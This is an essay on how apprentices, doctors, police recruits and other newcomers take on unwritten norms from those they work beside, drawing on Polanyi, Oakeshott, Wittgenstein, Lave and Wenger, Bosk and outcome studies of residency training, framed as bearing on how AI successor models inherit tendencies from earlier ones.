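# How professions, crafts, religious communities and organizations pass on values without written rules, and what this suggests about AI successors

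## How values can pass to newcomers without written rules

People who enter a trade, a profession or a religious community learn much of what it counts as good conduct by taking part, copying others and being corrected. Written rules, where a group has them, cover only part of this. The same process now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because developers train new language models partly on the outputs or judgments of older ones. A successor (an AI model that replaces an earlier one that helped to shape it in this way) may pick up tendencies that nobody wrote down, and developers have to decide how much to state as an explicit goal and how much to pass on by example.

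Children in American primary schools play a version of tag in which a touch passes on an imaginary infection called "cooties". A six-year-old who joins the school learns about it from the other children, though no one tells her a rule about whom to avoid. She sees them run from a touch and notices that the fear continues after the game. Sometimes she also notices that one child seems to carry the infection permanently and has nobody to play with. Adults have little or nothing to do with it. Morin (2011), in *When does psychology drive culture?*, reports that of forty-five people whom Sue Samuelson asked about cooties, all but one had first heard of them from another child.

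The girl has learned a norm, a standard of conduct that members of a group expect of one another. She has probably also acquired a disposition, a stable tendency to act or judge in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whether or not its holder can state it. If she can tell at once who "has" cooties but can't really explain how, she has tacit knowledge, which shows in what a person does but which the person can't fully put into words. If a teacher wrote down the official rules of cooties, that would be codification, the putting of a practice or an unwritten body of norms into an authoritative text. "Values" here means norms and dispositions that concern good and bad conduct, or good and bad work. They need not be admirable, since the norms of cooties can leave a child with nobody to play with.

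### Why rules do not carry judgment by themselves

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with a cyclist who can keep his balance but can't say how, and may even have quite the wrong theory about it. In his later book *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" (infed, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). He argues that a skilled person attends to one thing while relying on many others. The cyclist attends to riding while relying on many small muscular movements, and his riding would break down if he turned his whole attention to them.

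Polanyi says recognition works the same way. We pick out a familiar face at a glance, yet any description of it would fit millions of people. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial features that a witness could use to assemble a likeness, but even that was only one clue among others. Medical students have the same difficulty with diseases. Their textbooks list the symptoms, but Polanyi thinks the list is useless until a student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

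Polanyi argues that instructions can teach a skill without fully describing it. They work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and in doing so discovers something that the teacher could not tell him. He allows that an observer can sometimes write down what the practitioner can't. Motion studies, for example, can pick out some of a cyclist's movements. In an experiment that he cites, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when questioned, although the right ones were easy to see once pointed out. But Polanyi thinks that an observer's description cannot supply the knack of putting the pieces back together.

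The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1947) argues in *Rationalism in Politics* that every activity involves both technical knowledge, which people can formulate in rules and learn from a book, and practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookery book contains the technique of cookery, but not everything a good cook knows. Diagnosis takes both kinds of knowledge, so a doctor's practical knowledge goes beyond bedside manner. Practical knowledge, he writes, "can neither be taught nor learned, but only imparted and acquired", through continuous contact with someone who constantly practises the art. A young scientist acquires in this way the judgment to tell when his technique is leading him astray.

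On this view, rules summarize a way of doing things that people already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) reports that Oakeshott called such rules "abridgments" of customs, habits, traditions and skills, and it gives the example of a sign that forbids vehicles in the park. Somebody still has to judge what counts as a vehicle. Oakeshott extended this idea from skills to morals. *The Roots of Conservatism*, an essay on his politics, describes his contrast between a moral life of explicit ideals, which people deliberate about, and one of character and habit.

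He says that nobody can formulate practical knowledge, but he doesn't prove a claim that strong, and Polanyi's example of the syllables suggests that people can formulate some of it. I think the weaker claim, that no formulation is enough on its own, survives this objection, because a reader still has to know how to cook from even a fuller cookery book.

An example in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggests that a more complete set of rules would not ensure that newcomers apply them as intended. A pupil has learned to continue number series on command. Given the order "+2", he continues correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". His work up to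 1000 fits both this reading and the teacher's. The teacher could add a second rule about how to apply the first, but the pupil would have to apply that one too, and might again do so in his own way.

Wittgenstein concludes that following a rule cannot ultimately be a matter of interpreting it. People follow a signpost because they have been trained to and because there is an established custom of using signposts. Philosophers dispute how sceptical this conclusion is, but the point about teaching doesn't depend on which side is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, Robert Fogelin and Saul Kripke read him as accepting that no fact settles whether someone is following a rule, while Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, among others, reject that reading.

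Wittgenstein's pupil went wrong after a long run of examples, so the case counts against teaching by examples alone as much as by rules alone. Repeating the old examples doesn't correct him. But only a teacher who is still watching when the pupil writes 1004 after 1000 can notice the mistake. Wittgenstein describes ordinary teaching as an exchange in which the teacher does something, the pupil does it after him, and the teacher responds with agreement, rejection, expectation or encouragement.

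### What an unwritten norm costs

There is also a serious case for written rules, and Polanyi himself supplies part of it. In a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he says that an apprentice unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including those the master does not know he follows, and that only someone who imitates the master uncritically can do this. Such an apprentice will presumably pick up the master's bad habits too, and he can hardly object to a rule that neither of them has ever put into words. In its account of Oakeshott, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cautions that experience and judgment are fallible.

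Without written rules, it is also harder for a group to check whether it still follows the same values. Wittgenstein remarks that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. A group with no text, no outside inspector and no memory older than its oldest member has little to go on except its feeling that it is carrying on as before. Wittgenstein's pupil, who was told to keep adding 2 and wrote 1004 after 1000, had the same feeling.

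The Kwaio, who live in the mountains of Malaita in the Solomon Islands, believe in ancestral spirits called *adalo*, and the belief may be two thousand years old. Morin draws on Roger Keesing's fieldwork to show how easily its transmission could fail. The settlements were so small that some at times had no old men, or no middle-aged women. If custom allowed only an elderly woman to teach a certain practice, and only to a girl of the right age, the practice could die out because one person was missing. Nobody recorded what was lost, but Morin infers that many Kwaio practices vanished this way and that the simplest and most intuitive beliefs survived. Christian missionaries on the coast, meanwhile, could teach hundreds of people at a time a doctrine as puzzling as the Trinity, because they had standard institutions and techniques for teaching, storing and recalling it. Most of the islanders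 are now Christians.

### Channels and sources

Newcomers learn through several channels that convey different things. Watching a master shows them the whole performance, including the parts the master could not name, but not which parts matter. Being corrected as they do the work helps them narrow down which ones do. Advice is a kind of spoken rule and, like a recipe, is most useful to someone who already half knows the work. A story attaches praise or disgrace to a particular case and leaves the listener to work out which other cases are like it. Sanctions such as ridicule or exclusion show what the group won't tolerate, but often leave the offender to guess what it wanted instead.

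The sources differ too. Parents have years of close contact with very few learners. A master has recognized skill and the authority to correct, though the apprentice may see him only at work. Peers are always around but soon leave. In Morin's account of playground lore, about a sixth of a group of children aged six to twelve moves on every year, so after six years nobody may remain from the original group. A game that has lasted sixty years has therefore survived ten complete changes of membership, any of which could have ended it. In a village where a woman of fifty can teach a song to a child of five, sixty years may bring only one such risk. Morin suspects that children's rhymes are so catchy because the dull ones did not survive this turnover.

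### Random errors, a steady pull, and correction

Some copying errors are random, as when one apprentice tailor makes a seam slightly too wide and the next makes it slightly too narrow. Others go in the same direction every time, for instance because one way of doing the job is easier. Random errors can hide this bias over a short chain of learners, but not over a long one. Suppose each learner adds a random error of about 5 units and a constant bias of 1 unit. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of learners. After four learners, the bias totals 4 units and the random errors typically total about 10. After a hundred learners, the bias totals 100 units and the random errors about 50.

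Baptismal names in the English parish of Warbleton, one of Morin's examples, show the difference. Between 1570 and 1630, under the influence of a zealous Puritan minister, 43 percent of the babies there received names such as Kill-Sin or Fight-The-Good-Fight-Of-Faith. Preachers elsewhere argued against the fashion, so the clergy as a whole did not push parents in a consistent direction. But the names had the same drawbacks everywhere. They were easy to mock, many were awkward to say, and most did not show whether a child was a boy or a girl, and they never caught on widely.

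Morin also describes a study in which Shaun Nichols had coders judge which rules in Erasmus's Renaissance guide to manners for boys forbade something disgusting. Most of the rules against disgusting things are still in force, and most of the others are not. Morin calls the psychology behind such explanations speculative, and he points out that a few years after publication, Erasmus's prestige might have hidden any effect of disgust. One very influential person can maintain a norm for a while even when it goes against people's general tendencies.

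The natural level of a behaviour is the level people settle into when no tradition influences them. Drift is change in a norm that nobody decided on, and a steady pull towards the natural level is one cause of it. If each generation of learners keeps the same share of the distance, the arithmetic is that of compound interest in reverse:

d(n) = d(0) × rⁿ

Here d(0) is the distance between the norm and its natural level at the start, d(n) is the distance after n generations, and r is the share of the distance that each generation keeps. After ten generations, about 35 percent of the distance is left if r = 0.9, and about 0.1 percent if r = 0.5. Suppose a workshop expects ten hours of hand finishing on a coat and tailors left to themselves would do two, so the starting distance is eight hours. After ten generations, the workshop expects a little under five hours if r = 0.9, and two hours and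 about half a minute if r = 0.5.

Arbitrary habits in laboratory chains roughly follow this arithmetic. Morin reports that few of them outlast a dozen transmissions, even when more than 90 percent of people imitate. If each person copies with a probability of 0.9, a habit has only about a 28 percent chance of being copied twelve times in a row. Other experimenters measure the pull itself by replacing the members of a group one by one. Real traditions won't keep one constant r for centuries, and the natural level can move.

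Correction is any process that detects a departure from a norm and reverses it. How much it helps depends on what the corrector compares the newcomer with. A master who compares the apprentice with his own practice, and reverses a share c of the apprentice's loss, raises r to r + c(1 − r). That slows the decline without stopping it, because the master has already drifted from his own master. If an inspector instead compares each generation with the original standard, and reverses a share c of the whole departure, the distance stops shrinking and settles at c / (1 − r(1 − c)) of its starting value. If each correction reverses half of the error (c = 0.5), the distance left after ten generations is as follows.

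| Share kept per generation (r) | No correction | Master corrects by his own practice | Inspector corrects by the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 60% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6% | 67% |

The best argument for codification is probably that a written text can serve as a fixed standard, but successive readers may come to apply the same words differently, as Wittgenstein's pupil did with "+2". The formula also doesn't account for whether a norm deserves to last. Strict correction would preserve the shunning of a child said to have cooties as well as it would preserve careful tailoring.

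Four questions help in comparing one tradition with another:

1. What did the newcomers actually take over: a skill, a norm, a disposition, or only the outward behaviour?
2. Through which channel did they get it, and from whom?
3. What corrected errors, and did it compare people with their immediate teachers or with something that stayed put?
4. If somebody wrote the practice down, what changed?

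## Apprentice tailors, midwives and butchers

Between 1973 and 1978, the American anthropologist Jean Lave made five trips to Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, to study Vai and Gola tailors who worked in wooden, tin-roofed shops along a path by the river. She recalls in *Apprenticeship in Critical Ethnographic Practice* (2011) that she wanted to challenge psychologists who thought nothing could train the mind as well as schooling. She writes in *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* that about 250 masters and apprentices worked along the path. They made mostly ready-to-wear trousers, a pair or two at a time, and spent each day's profit on materials for the next few pairs.

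### How a tailor learned to tell good trousers from bad

An apprentice first learned to sew by hand, work a treadle sewing machine and press clothes. He then learned to make garments in a set order, starting with hats and drawers for children, moving on to more formal outer clothes and ending with a suit called the "Higher Heights". For each garment, he learned the production steps in reverse. He began with finishing, such as attaching buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together and finally to cut them out. The apprenticeship took five years on average. Lave describes this order in *Situated Learning* (1991), which she wrote with Etienne Wenger, and *Stories from "Situated Learning"* reprints long extracts from it.

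Lave explains that the reversed order helps the apprentice understand how a garment is made. He starts with buttons and cuffs on a nearly finished garment, so he sees how the whole should come out. Sewing then shows him how the pieces fit together, which explains why the cutter gave them their shapes. The order also keeps failures rare, especially serious ones, presumably in part to save cloth. An apprentice can unpick a crooked hem, but he can't undo a bad cut, and a shop that depends on each day's sales can't waste much material on his mistakes.

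Each operation had two phases, which Lave calls "way in" and "practice". On the way in, the apprentice watched others and tried to produce a rough first version. In the practice phase he repeated the whole operation, even when he was already good at some parts and bad at others.

In *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice*, Lave writes that apprenticeships usually involve no outside tests and little praise or blame, because the learner and everyone around him can see his progress in the work. An apprentice tailor could also compare his work with the finished trousers that passed through the shop every day, and with that of the masters, journeymen and other apprentices who worked beside him at different levels of skill. Lave calls the masters "embodied exemplars" of what the apprentices were becoming.

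In *Tailor-made Experiments and Evaluating the Intellectual Consequences of Apprenticeship Training* (1977), Lave says she also watched the tailors challenge each other to estimate the waist of a pair of trousers by eye. A tape measure can settle such a contest, and masters and beginners get the same reading from it, so this part of the standard doesn't depend on any one master's habits. But most of what makes trousers good can't be measured with a tape. An apprentice who wanted to know whether a seam was neat enough could only compare it with other people's seams or see whether anyone complained.

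Lave turned the guessing game into an experiment. She asked tailors to estimate the length of waistbands, then loops of string, then straight pieces of string, then pieces of wood. In another 18 problems, they had to give the hip and fly measurements for a certain waist size, which was sometimes ordinary and sometimes very large or very small. She expected tailoring experience to help less as the problems became less familiar, and her preliminary results fit this. The tailors had apparently learned to judge trouser measurements more than length in general.

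Lave later studied the tailors' arithmetic. Some of them had learned one set of methods in the shop and another at school. Lave (1980), in *What's Special about Experiments as Contexts for Thinking*, reports that these men used school methods when she tested them but shop methods at work. The men who knew only the shop methods used a laborious version of them in the test, one she never saw in the shop, and seemed to invent some of the steps on the spot. At work, a tailor busy with a customer would pass a sum to a colleague, or two men would check a result together, but the test didn't allow this. What these tailors did in the test was a poor guide to what they did on an ordinary day, so examining an apprentice may not show what he has really learned from his master.

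According to Lave, at least 85 percent of those who started an apprenticeship finished it and went on working as tailors. The order in which they learned to make garments, from children's underwear to the formal suit, also taught them which clothes went with which people and occasions in Liberian society. They learned how to make a living and why a master deserved respect. Lave found that they had a strong sense of their own worth, although they were very poor.

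### Midwives, quartermasters and alcoholics who no longer drink

The tailors' apprenticeship began and ended with ceremony, but among the Yucatec Maya of Mexico, a girl who will become a midwife may not be considered an apprentice at all. Brigitte Jordan's fieldwork, quoted in *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, describes how such a girl grows up with a mother or grandmother who is a midwife. She sits quietly in a corner during a prenatal massage and hears stories of difficult births. Later she carries messages and fetches supplies. Once she has had a child of her own, she may come along to a birth, perhaps because her grandmother needs someone to walk with, and end up supporting the woman in labour as other women supported her.

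At some point she may decide she wants to do this work. She then pays closer attention but still rarely asks a question, and the older woman thinks of her mainly as useful help. She takes over the routine and tedious tasks first and the birth of the placenta last, because in Yucatán that is the most significant part. She has known since childhood that a midwife has to go out at all hours, and she understood this as an obligation as well as a fact about the job long before she learned to massage anyone.

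Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a fellowship whose members help one another stop drinking, differs from both cases because it has written texts. Its Twelve Steps set out the path to sobriety, and it publishes members' life stories. Carol Cain studied how newcomers learn to tell such stories about themselves, and Lave and Wenger use her work as one of their cases. A person at a first meeting may only pick up a white chip, which signals an intention not to drink for the next 24 hours. Experienced members may tell hour-long stories that they have polished for months or years.

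Newcomers first describe their lives in ordinary terms rather than AA's. The others seldom correct them unless they contradict AA's beliefs. The next speaker picks up the parts of a newcomer's account that fit, adds a similar episode with AA's interpretation of it, and passes over the rest. Newcomers gradually learn to tell their own story as that of an alcoholic who doesn't drink, and to see their past that way. Eventually they may visit someone who is still drinking, as part of the twelfth step, and tell the story as experienced members.

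Cain says that knowing AA's propositions about alcohol isn't enough, since members must apply them to their own lives and show others that they have done so. Lave and Wenger go further in a passage quoted in *5.4 Form of the Master*. They write that even where a group hands down a fixed doctrine, the group's ability to reproduce itself comes from the ways people take part together, not from the doctrine. The AA case can't support a claim that strong. The newcomers Cain studied learned from both meetings and texts, so her work can't show how well meetings alone would have kept AA's beliefs steady.

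Law students at the al-Azhar mosque in nineteenth-century Cairo worked with texts even more closely, in an example Lave takes from the historian Timothy Mitchell. They began with the Quran, then moved on to sayings attributed to the Prophet and then to commentaries. They sat in a circle, where each person's place depended on his command of the text under study. There was no separate curriculum, because the order in which the texts interpret one another was also the order in which a working scholar used them. The students still learned by taking part, but the activity they took part in was reading.

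Lave and Wenger's other example of successful apprenticeship comes from Edwin Hutchins's study of United States Navy quartermasters, the sailors who plot a ship's position. When the ship moves into a harbour, six of them do this together. Beginners read the depth or take bearings, and as they gain experience they move towards the chart on which the team combines the readings. The readings follow the same path, so the sailor who receives one has usually done the job of the sailor who took it and can spot a mistake in it. Hutchins adds that the most people on the team know the entry-level tasks and the fewest know the expert tasks. The team therefore catches beginners' errors well, but when the most senior person makes a mistake, few of the others know enough to notice.

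### Skill, standards and identity

These newcomers all learn by doing small but real parts of the work of a group that accepts them. Lave and Wenger call this *legitimate peripheral participation*. The apprentice tailor sews buttons on trousers that somebody will buy. He works at the edge of the job, where he can do little damage but can see the rest of the work. The others accept that he has a right to be there and expect him to become one of them. He is joining a *community of practice*, a group whose members share a kind of work and the standards for doing it well.

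Lave argues that becoming skilled and becoming a member are one process, whereas the usual view is that a person first acquires knowledge and skill and may then develop a professional identity. She also argues that the wish to be a certain kind of person motivates and shapes the learning. In a passage quoted in STS Infrastructures, she describes the aim of the apprenticeship as becoming a respected, practising participant among other tailors. That respect depends on the other tailors' standards, so an apprentice who wants it has a reason to care about those standards as well as to know them.

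That makes the account attractive as a model of how people learn values. A newcomer can learn from a rule what the group demands, but not why he should want to comply. An apprentice who wants to be a master already has a reason, and he learns what the standard requires from hundreds of garments, some of which raise problems that no rule would have covered.

This reading goes beyond what Lave and Wenger set out to show. They wrote about learning and did not compare the standards of one generation of tailors with those of the next. In an extract in *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, they call their concept "an analytical viewpoint on learning" and deny that it is a teaching technique. Lave also rejects the idea that learning transfers knowledge into people, and she expects practices to change because newcomers have to continue their elders' work and eventually replace them. A person can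 also meet a standard without valuing it. An apprentice who sews neat seams may be proud of good work, or may only want to sell the trousers. AA comes closest to testing whether people hold a value, since members have to stay sober when nobody from the group is there, but a good story at a meeting is only indirect evidence of what the teller does at home.

### Butchers who could not see the cutting, and police recruits who saw too much

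Lave and Wenger's fifth case is an apprenticeship that failed. Hannah Marshall studied apprentice butchers in American supermarkets, who combined work in a store with classes at a trade school. The classes led to a certificate that counted as six months of the apprenticeship, so apprentices who earned it could get a journeyman's pay and status after two and a half years on the job. Teachers taught the techniques used in the shops where they had once worked. Apprentices learned to make wholesale cuts that supermarkets didn't use and to sharpen knives, although a company now collected dull knives and delivered sharp ones.

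Store managers made money by having skilled cutters repeat a few short tasks quickly, and they put apprentices wherever they were immediately useful, usually at the meat-wrapping machine. An apprentice who ran it well stayed there until another apprentice arrived, which could take years. In some stores, the machine stood where apprentices couldn't see the journeymen cut. A district manager once told an apprentice to take some badly arranged trays of meat back to the journeymen. The apprentice was afraid to go. "I feel so out of place there," he said of the back room. He had neither the knowledge nor the standing to tell the journeymen their work wasn't good enough.

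Apprentices in both trades did simple tasks that earned money for somebody else, so kindness alone doesn't explain the contrast with the tailors. The tailor's apprentice sewed buttons on the kind of garment he would later learn to cut, and he worked among people who were cutting it. The butcher's apprentice wrapped meat after others had made all the decisions about it. Marshall also found that apprentices got more practice at cutting in poor neighbourhoods, where a spoiled piece of meat cost less. We can't tell from the butchers' case which obstacle mattered most, because the useless classes, the division of labour and the layout of the room all hindered learning.

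The process can break down, as it did with the butchers, but it worked very well among police recruits, who learned norms that few people would defend. John Van Maanen, who studied organizations, joined a class of recruits at the police academy of a large American city and later rode with officers on patrol. In *Observations on the Making of Policemen* (1973), he describes strict discipline and many petty rules at the academy. Recruits learned to cover for one another and picked up much of the lore of the job from instructors' stories about the street. Experienced officers later told them on patrol that the academy had little to do with real police work.

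A recruit now spent his shifts beside a veteran whose approval he needed and whose reactions showed him how to behave. Recruits learned that hard work was risky for their careers, so they tried not to draw attention to themselves. An officer who looked for things to do had more chances to make a mistake or attract a complaint, and the department punished trouble more reliably than it rewarded effort. In *Police Socialization* (1975), Van Maanen followed recruits using questionnaires and observation, and found that they quickly adopted the veterans' attitudes to effort and to the department.

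Recruits did real work, started with a small share of it and won acceptance as they came to act like the others. These are all the features that made the tailors' apprenticeship effective. The evidence comes from a single force half a century ago, and people in many jobs lose some of their enthusiasm in the first year. Still, the recruits' questionnaire answers changed after they joined, which suggests that the force had not simply hired people who avoided effort. The force had plenty of written rules, but it was the veterans who saw how a recruit behaved each day, and they corrected him towards their own norm, much as a master tailor would.

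### Power, teaching and the problem of refutation

In *Re-embedding Situatedness* (2003), Alessia Contu and Hugh Willmott object that writers on organizations have turned the theory into a picture of harmonious groups. They ask who controls access to the work and whose interests the learning serves. A study of photocopier technicians, for instance, can praise the clever repairs the men teach one another but say little about the company that profits from them. In *Situating Cognition* (2002), Hansman and Wilson complain that their own field, adult education, has also misappropriated some of the theory's central ideas.

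Contu and Willmott find more attention to power in the 1991 book than in its followers' work, which is also the best defence of Lave. The butchers' case is about who has access to skilled work and why. Lave writes that European and American apprenticeship has a deservedly ugly reputation for exploiting children. In *Learning as Participation in Communities of Practice* (1992), she draws on Erylene Piper-Mandy's research into African American students, who took part at the edge of university life but lacked the full membership that other students could expect.

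Lave treats the tailors more gently. She thinks that in recent African history apprenticeship rarely gave masters enough power to commit the abuses common in Europe, and she acknowledges that she admired what she saw in Monrovia. The high completion rate fits her view, but it would also fit a city where a poor young man who left his master had nowhere better to go.

In *Learning as Peripheral Participation in Communities of Practice*, Alison Fuller and colleagues (2005) studied apprentices in British steel companies and also schoolteachers. They argue that Lave and Wenger dismiss formal teaching too quickly, since courses away from the job can give apprentices knowledge that daily work doesn't. They also point out that many newcomers are not beginners. A teacher who moves to another school after twenty years brings habits and convictions with her, and her new colleagues may learn from her.

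The sociologist Howard Becker had argued that apprentices suffer because teaching is scarce and they have to get it for themselves. Lave replies that apprentices have other ways to learn if they see the whole of the work from the start and have people at every level of skill around them. Brown and Duguid (1996), in *Stolen Knowledge*, make a similar point with a story from the poet Rabindranath Tagore. A great musician staying at Tagore's house set out to teach him music. Tagore learned nothing that way, but he picked up a certain amount by himself. Such examples show that people can learn without lessons, but not that lessons add nothing. When Lave tested her tailors, those who had been to school had a second kind of arithmetic to fall back on.

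The point about experienced newcomers is easier to accommodate. Lave herself complains that researchers talk about "novices" as if these people had no history and lacked only chemistry or physics. Everyone who comes to AA has a past, and much of the work there is reinterpreting it. The two navy chiefs Hutchins knew best preferred trainees who hadn't been to navigation school, because such trainees had no bad habits to break. A newcomer's existing beliefs therefore help determine which norms they adopt, although we can learn little from Lave and Wenger's cases about how this happens.

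The hardest objection to answer is that nothing could count against the theory. Lave writes, "People only learn in practice, they always learn in practice," meaning that learning is an aspect of everything people do, and the only question is what they learn. Even someone who became an expert by studying a book alone would have learned in practice, because reading is a practice. The idea of a community is just as broad, since the examples in Wenger's *Prologue* include garage bands, radio amateurs and scientists who write to one another. The argument can also become circular, because one can say that apprentices who learn had access to the practice and that something blocked access for those who don't.

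Lave and Wenger can reply that they offer a viewpoint, not a hypothesis, and that it is useful because it helps people notice things, such as where a wrapping machine stands. That is fair, but a viewpoint alone gives no reason to expect that newcomers in another setting will adopt the values of the people they work with.

Researchers can test narrower claims from these cases if they record apprentices' access to skilled work separately from what the apprentices learn. Suppose a supermarket chain randomly assigned apprentices to stores where they could or could not see the journeymen at work. If both groups cut meat equally well two years later and were equally strict about a bad tray of meat, that would count against Lave and Wenger's explanation of the butchers' failure. Nobody seems to have tried this with butchers, but hospitals train large numbers of doctors in different places and keep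 records of what they do afterwards.

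## Doctors in hospital training

After medical school, an American doctor usually spends three to six years as a resident, learning a specialty by treating patients in a hospital under the supervision of senior doctors called attendings. Residency is legitimate peripheral participation on a large scale, but unlike the tailors of Monrovia, doctors also have written codes of ethics and go to lectures about them. Researchers can therefore compare what the profession teaches with what its newcomers pick up.

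New doctors in Britain have to act ethically to pass the Foundation Programme, the two years of training that follow medical school. The programme refers them to *Good Medical Practice*, published by the council that regulates British doctors. *A Personal Critical Analysis of the Foundation Programme Curriculum* points out that this document requires a good standard of care but doesn't define good or bad care. Trainees may have to learn from senior colleagues what counts as good or bad care on a ward.

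Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks brought the term "hidden curriculum" into medical education in 1994. A 2025 scoping review, *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education*, traces the term to Jackson, who in 1968 described the tacit ways students acquire knowledge and behaviour outside their official courses. Hafferty uses it for what students learn from an organization's structure and culture, as distinct from the formal curriculum, which a school announces and lectures on, and from informal, unscripted teaching between people. For example, if a hospital's timetable allows eight minutes for telling a patient that she is dying, trainees learn how much that conversation matters there.

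*The Hidden Curriculum*, an article on whether the hidden curriculum might be a good thing, also lists jokes and silences among the ways it is conveyed. The article reports Hafferty's view that most of what students learn in medical school comes from the hidden curriculum. *Learning professionalism through hidden curriculum* notes that researchers disagree about what the term covers, which makes this view hard to test. Like Lave's claim that people always learn in practice, the idea doesn't establish what trainees actually learn or whether it lasts, so researchers still have to find out.

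### Which mistakes surgeons forgive

The sociologist Charles Bosk spent eighteen months in the 1970s among the surgeons of an elite American teaching hospital. His book *Forgive and Remember* (1979) describes how they sorted mistakes. A surgeon's essay for the Association for Academic Surgery illustrates his categories. A technical error is a failure of skill, such as a badly placed stitch, and an error of judgment is choosing the wrong treatment. Surgeons expect everyone to make some errors of both kinds. A normative error is a failure of duty, as when a resident sleeps through a pager or doesn't tell a senior colleague about a problem with a patient.

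*The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of attitudes to medical error in Britain, reports that the surgeons Bosk studied forgave errors of technique and judgment as long as the person didn't repeat them, and could even use them to teach. But attendings fiercely reprimanded breaches of duty, including bad timekeeping, because they saw these as moral failings that also reflected badly on the offender's superiors.

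An attending can't be in every room at night, so he relies on residents to admit their mistakes. Somebody can repair the damage if a resident reports a slip at once, but if he hides it, the attending no longer knows what is happening to the patient. Surgeons review deaths and complications at a regular meeting, the morbidity and mortality conference, where the attending takes most of the responsibility for errors of technique and judgment. Residents see there that a senior surgeon can admit a mistake in front of his colleagues and keep his position, which they could hardly learn from a sentence about honesty in a code.

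Residents also have to learn individual attendings' own rules. Bosk calls breaking one a quasi-normative error. In an essay, one surgeon describes training under a thoracic surgeon who wanted every chest tube held in place with a silk stitch and a slip knot. Another wanted a plain stitch in Prolene, a synthetic thread. Each checked the tubes in clinic and rejected the other's method, while the trauma surgeons didn't care which was used.

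A rebuke over suture thread may sound just like a rebuke over a neglected patient, so a resident with only one teacher would struggle to tell that teacher's personal taste from a standard of the profession. Most residents have several teachers and can notice which demands those teachers share, but this only roughly separates taste from standards. Bosk found that how the surgeons classified a mistake depended partly on who the attending and the resident were, how smoothly things were going and the time of year.

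Correction in surgery also went mostly from senior to junior staff. *Is the "Surgical Personality" a Threat to Patient Safety?* (Bosk, 2006) discusses the case of a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia who needed a device for receiving drugs through a vein. The surgeon was having trouble and shouting at the team. An X-ray technician and the anaesthetist both saw that the guidewire seemed to have entered the heart, but neither said so, because the surgeon was known for berating people who offered advice. When the boy's condition worsened, the anaesthetist demanded that the surgeon drain the fluid around the heart, but the surgeon first removed the device and closed the wound. The boy improved only after the fluid was drained, and he needed another operation weeks later.

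Hutchins's junior sailors often knew too little to catch a senior man's mistake, but the technician and the anaesthetist knew enough and still kept quiet about the guidewire. Bosk contrasts their silence with the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where any crew member may wave off a landing. He recalls that the stories surgeons told one another during his fieldwork celebrated individual responsibility, and he wants them to celebrate teamwork instead.

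One of the surgeons Bosk followed was a tyrant who abused residents in public. Several colleagues matched this man's skill and results while treating people with respect. Bosk says that if he had followed only the tyrant, he might have mistaken the boorishness for part of the excellence. A resident could easily make the same mistake and copy the boorishness along with the skill.

Harsh correction has other harmful effects. Bosk notes that shaming people discourages them from sharing what they know about an error, so others repeat it. In a 2026 interview study, *Surgeons' Experiences After Surgical Errors*, one surgeon recalled losing confidence after a professor criticized them in front of others. Hospitals have been moving from blame towards learning from errors, according to *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care* (2025).

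### What doctors take with them from the place where they trained

Bosk watched residents being corrected, but he didn't follow them for decades afterwards to see which lessons they kept. Hospital and insurance records let researchers do this for thousands of doctors at once.

*Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes a study of 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The babies were delivered by 4,124 obstetricians who had trained in 107 residency programmes. Asch and his colleagues counted tears, bleeding, infections and other complications in the mothers, and sorted the programmes into five groups by how often their graduates' patients had a major complication. They adjusted for the mother's other illnesses, her insurance, the doctor's experience and several other factors. The major complication rate was 10.3 percent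 for graduates of the best fifth of programmes and 13.6 percent for graduates of the worst fifth.

The researchers ranked the programmes by the same outcome they then compared, so some gap was bound to appear. But chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it, because programmes whose graduates did well on one complication tended to do well on the others too.

The ranking might simply reflect which programmes attract good people. Asch and his colleagues had full licensing examination scores for 74 percent of the doctors, most of whom would have taken these tests around the start of residency. Adjusting for the scores hardly changed the ranking. Either the programmes taught something that mattered, or the examinations don't measure what makes a good obstetrician. Asch allows for both and adds that a patient choosing a doctor needn't care which is right, but the difference matters a great deal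 for the question of inheritance.

Complication rates also measure skill more than values. A doctor may have fewer complications because of greater dexterity rather than greater care. For some time, no other study had a comparable result. Of the 97 studies in a 2012 review, *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, only this study linked patients' outcomes to where their doctors had trained.

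How much doctors spend on patients is closer to a habit. Candice Chen and colleagues (2014) studied 2,851 family doctors and general internists (doctors who treat adults without surgery) and nearly half a million of their patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. The doctors had finished residency between 1992 and 2010, some in regions where Medicare spent a lot per patient and some in regions where it spent little. The study left out hospital-based doctors and those who mainly taught or did research, according to Sherbino in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 82*.

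George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014) reports that doctors trained in high-spending regions spent $1,847 more per patient than doctors trained in low-spending regions. The gap fell to $522 after Chen and her colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, the doctors and the communities. Those differences therefore account for about seven-tenths of the raw gap, and on this evidence training could explain at most the remaining $522. The pattern also held for doctors who had moved to lower-spending regions, so they weren't simply doing what everyone around them did.

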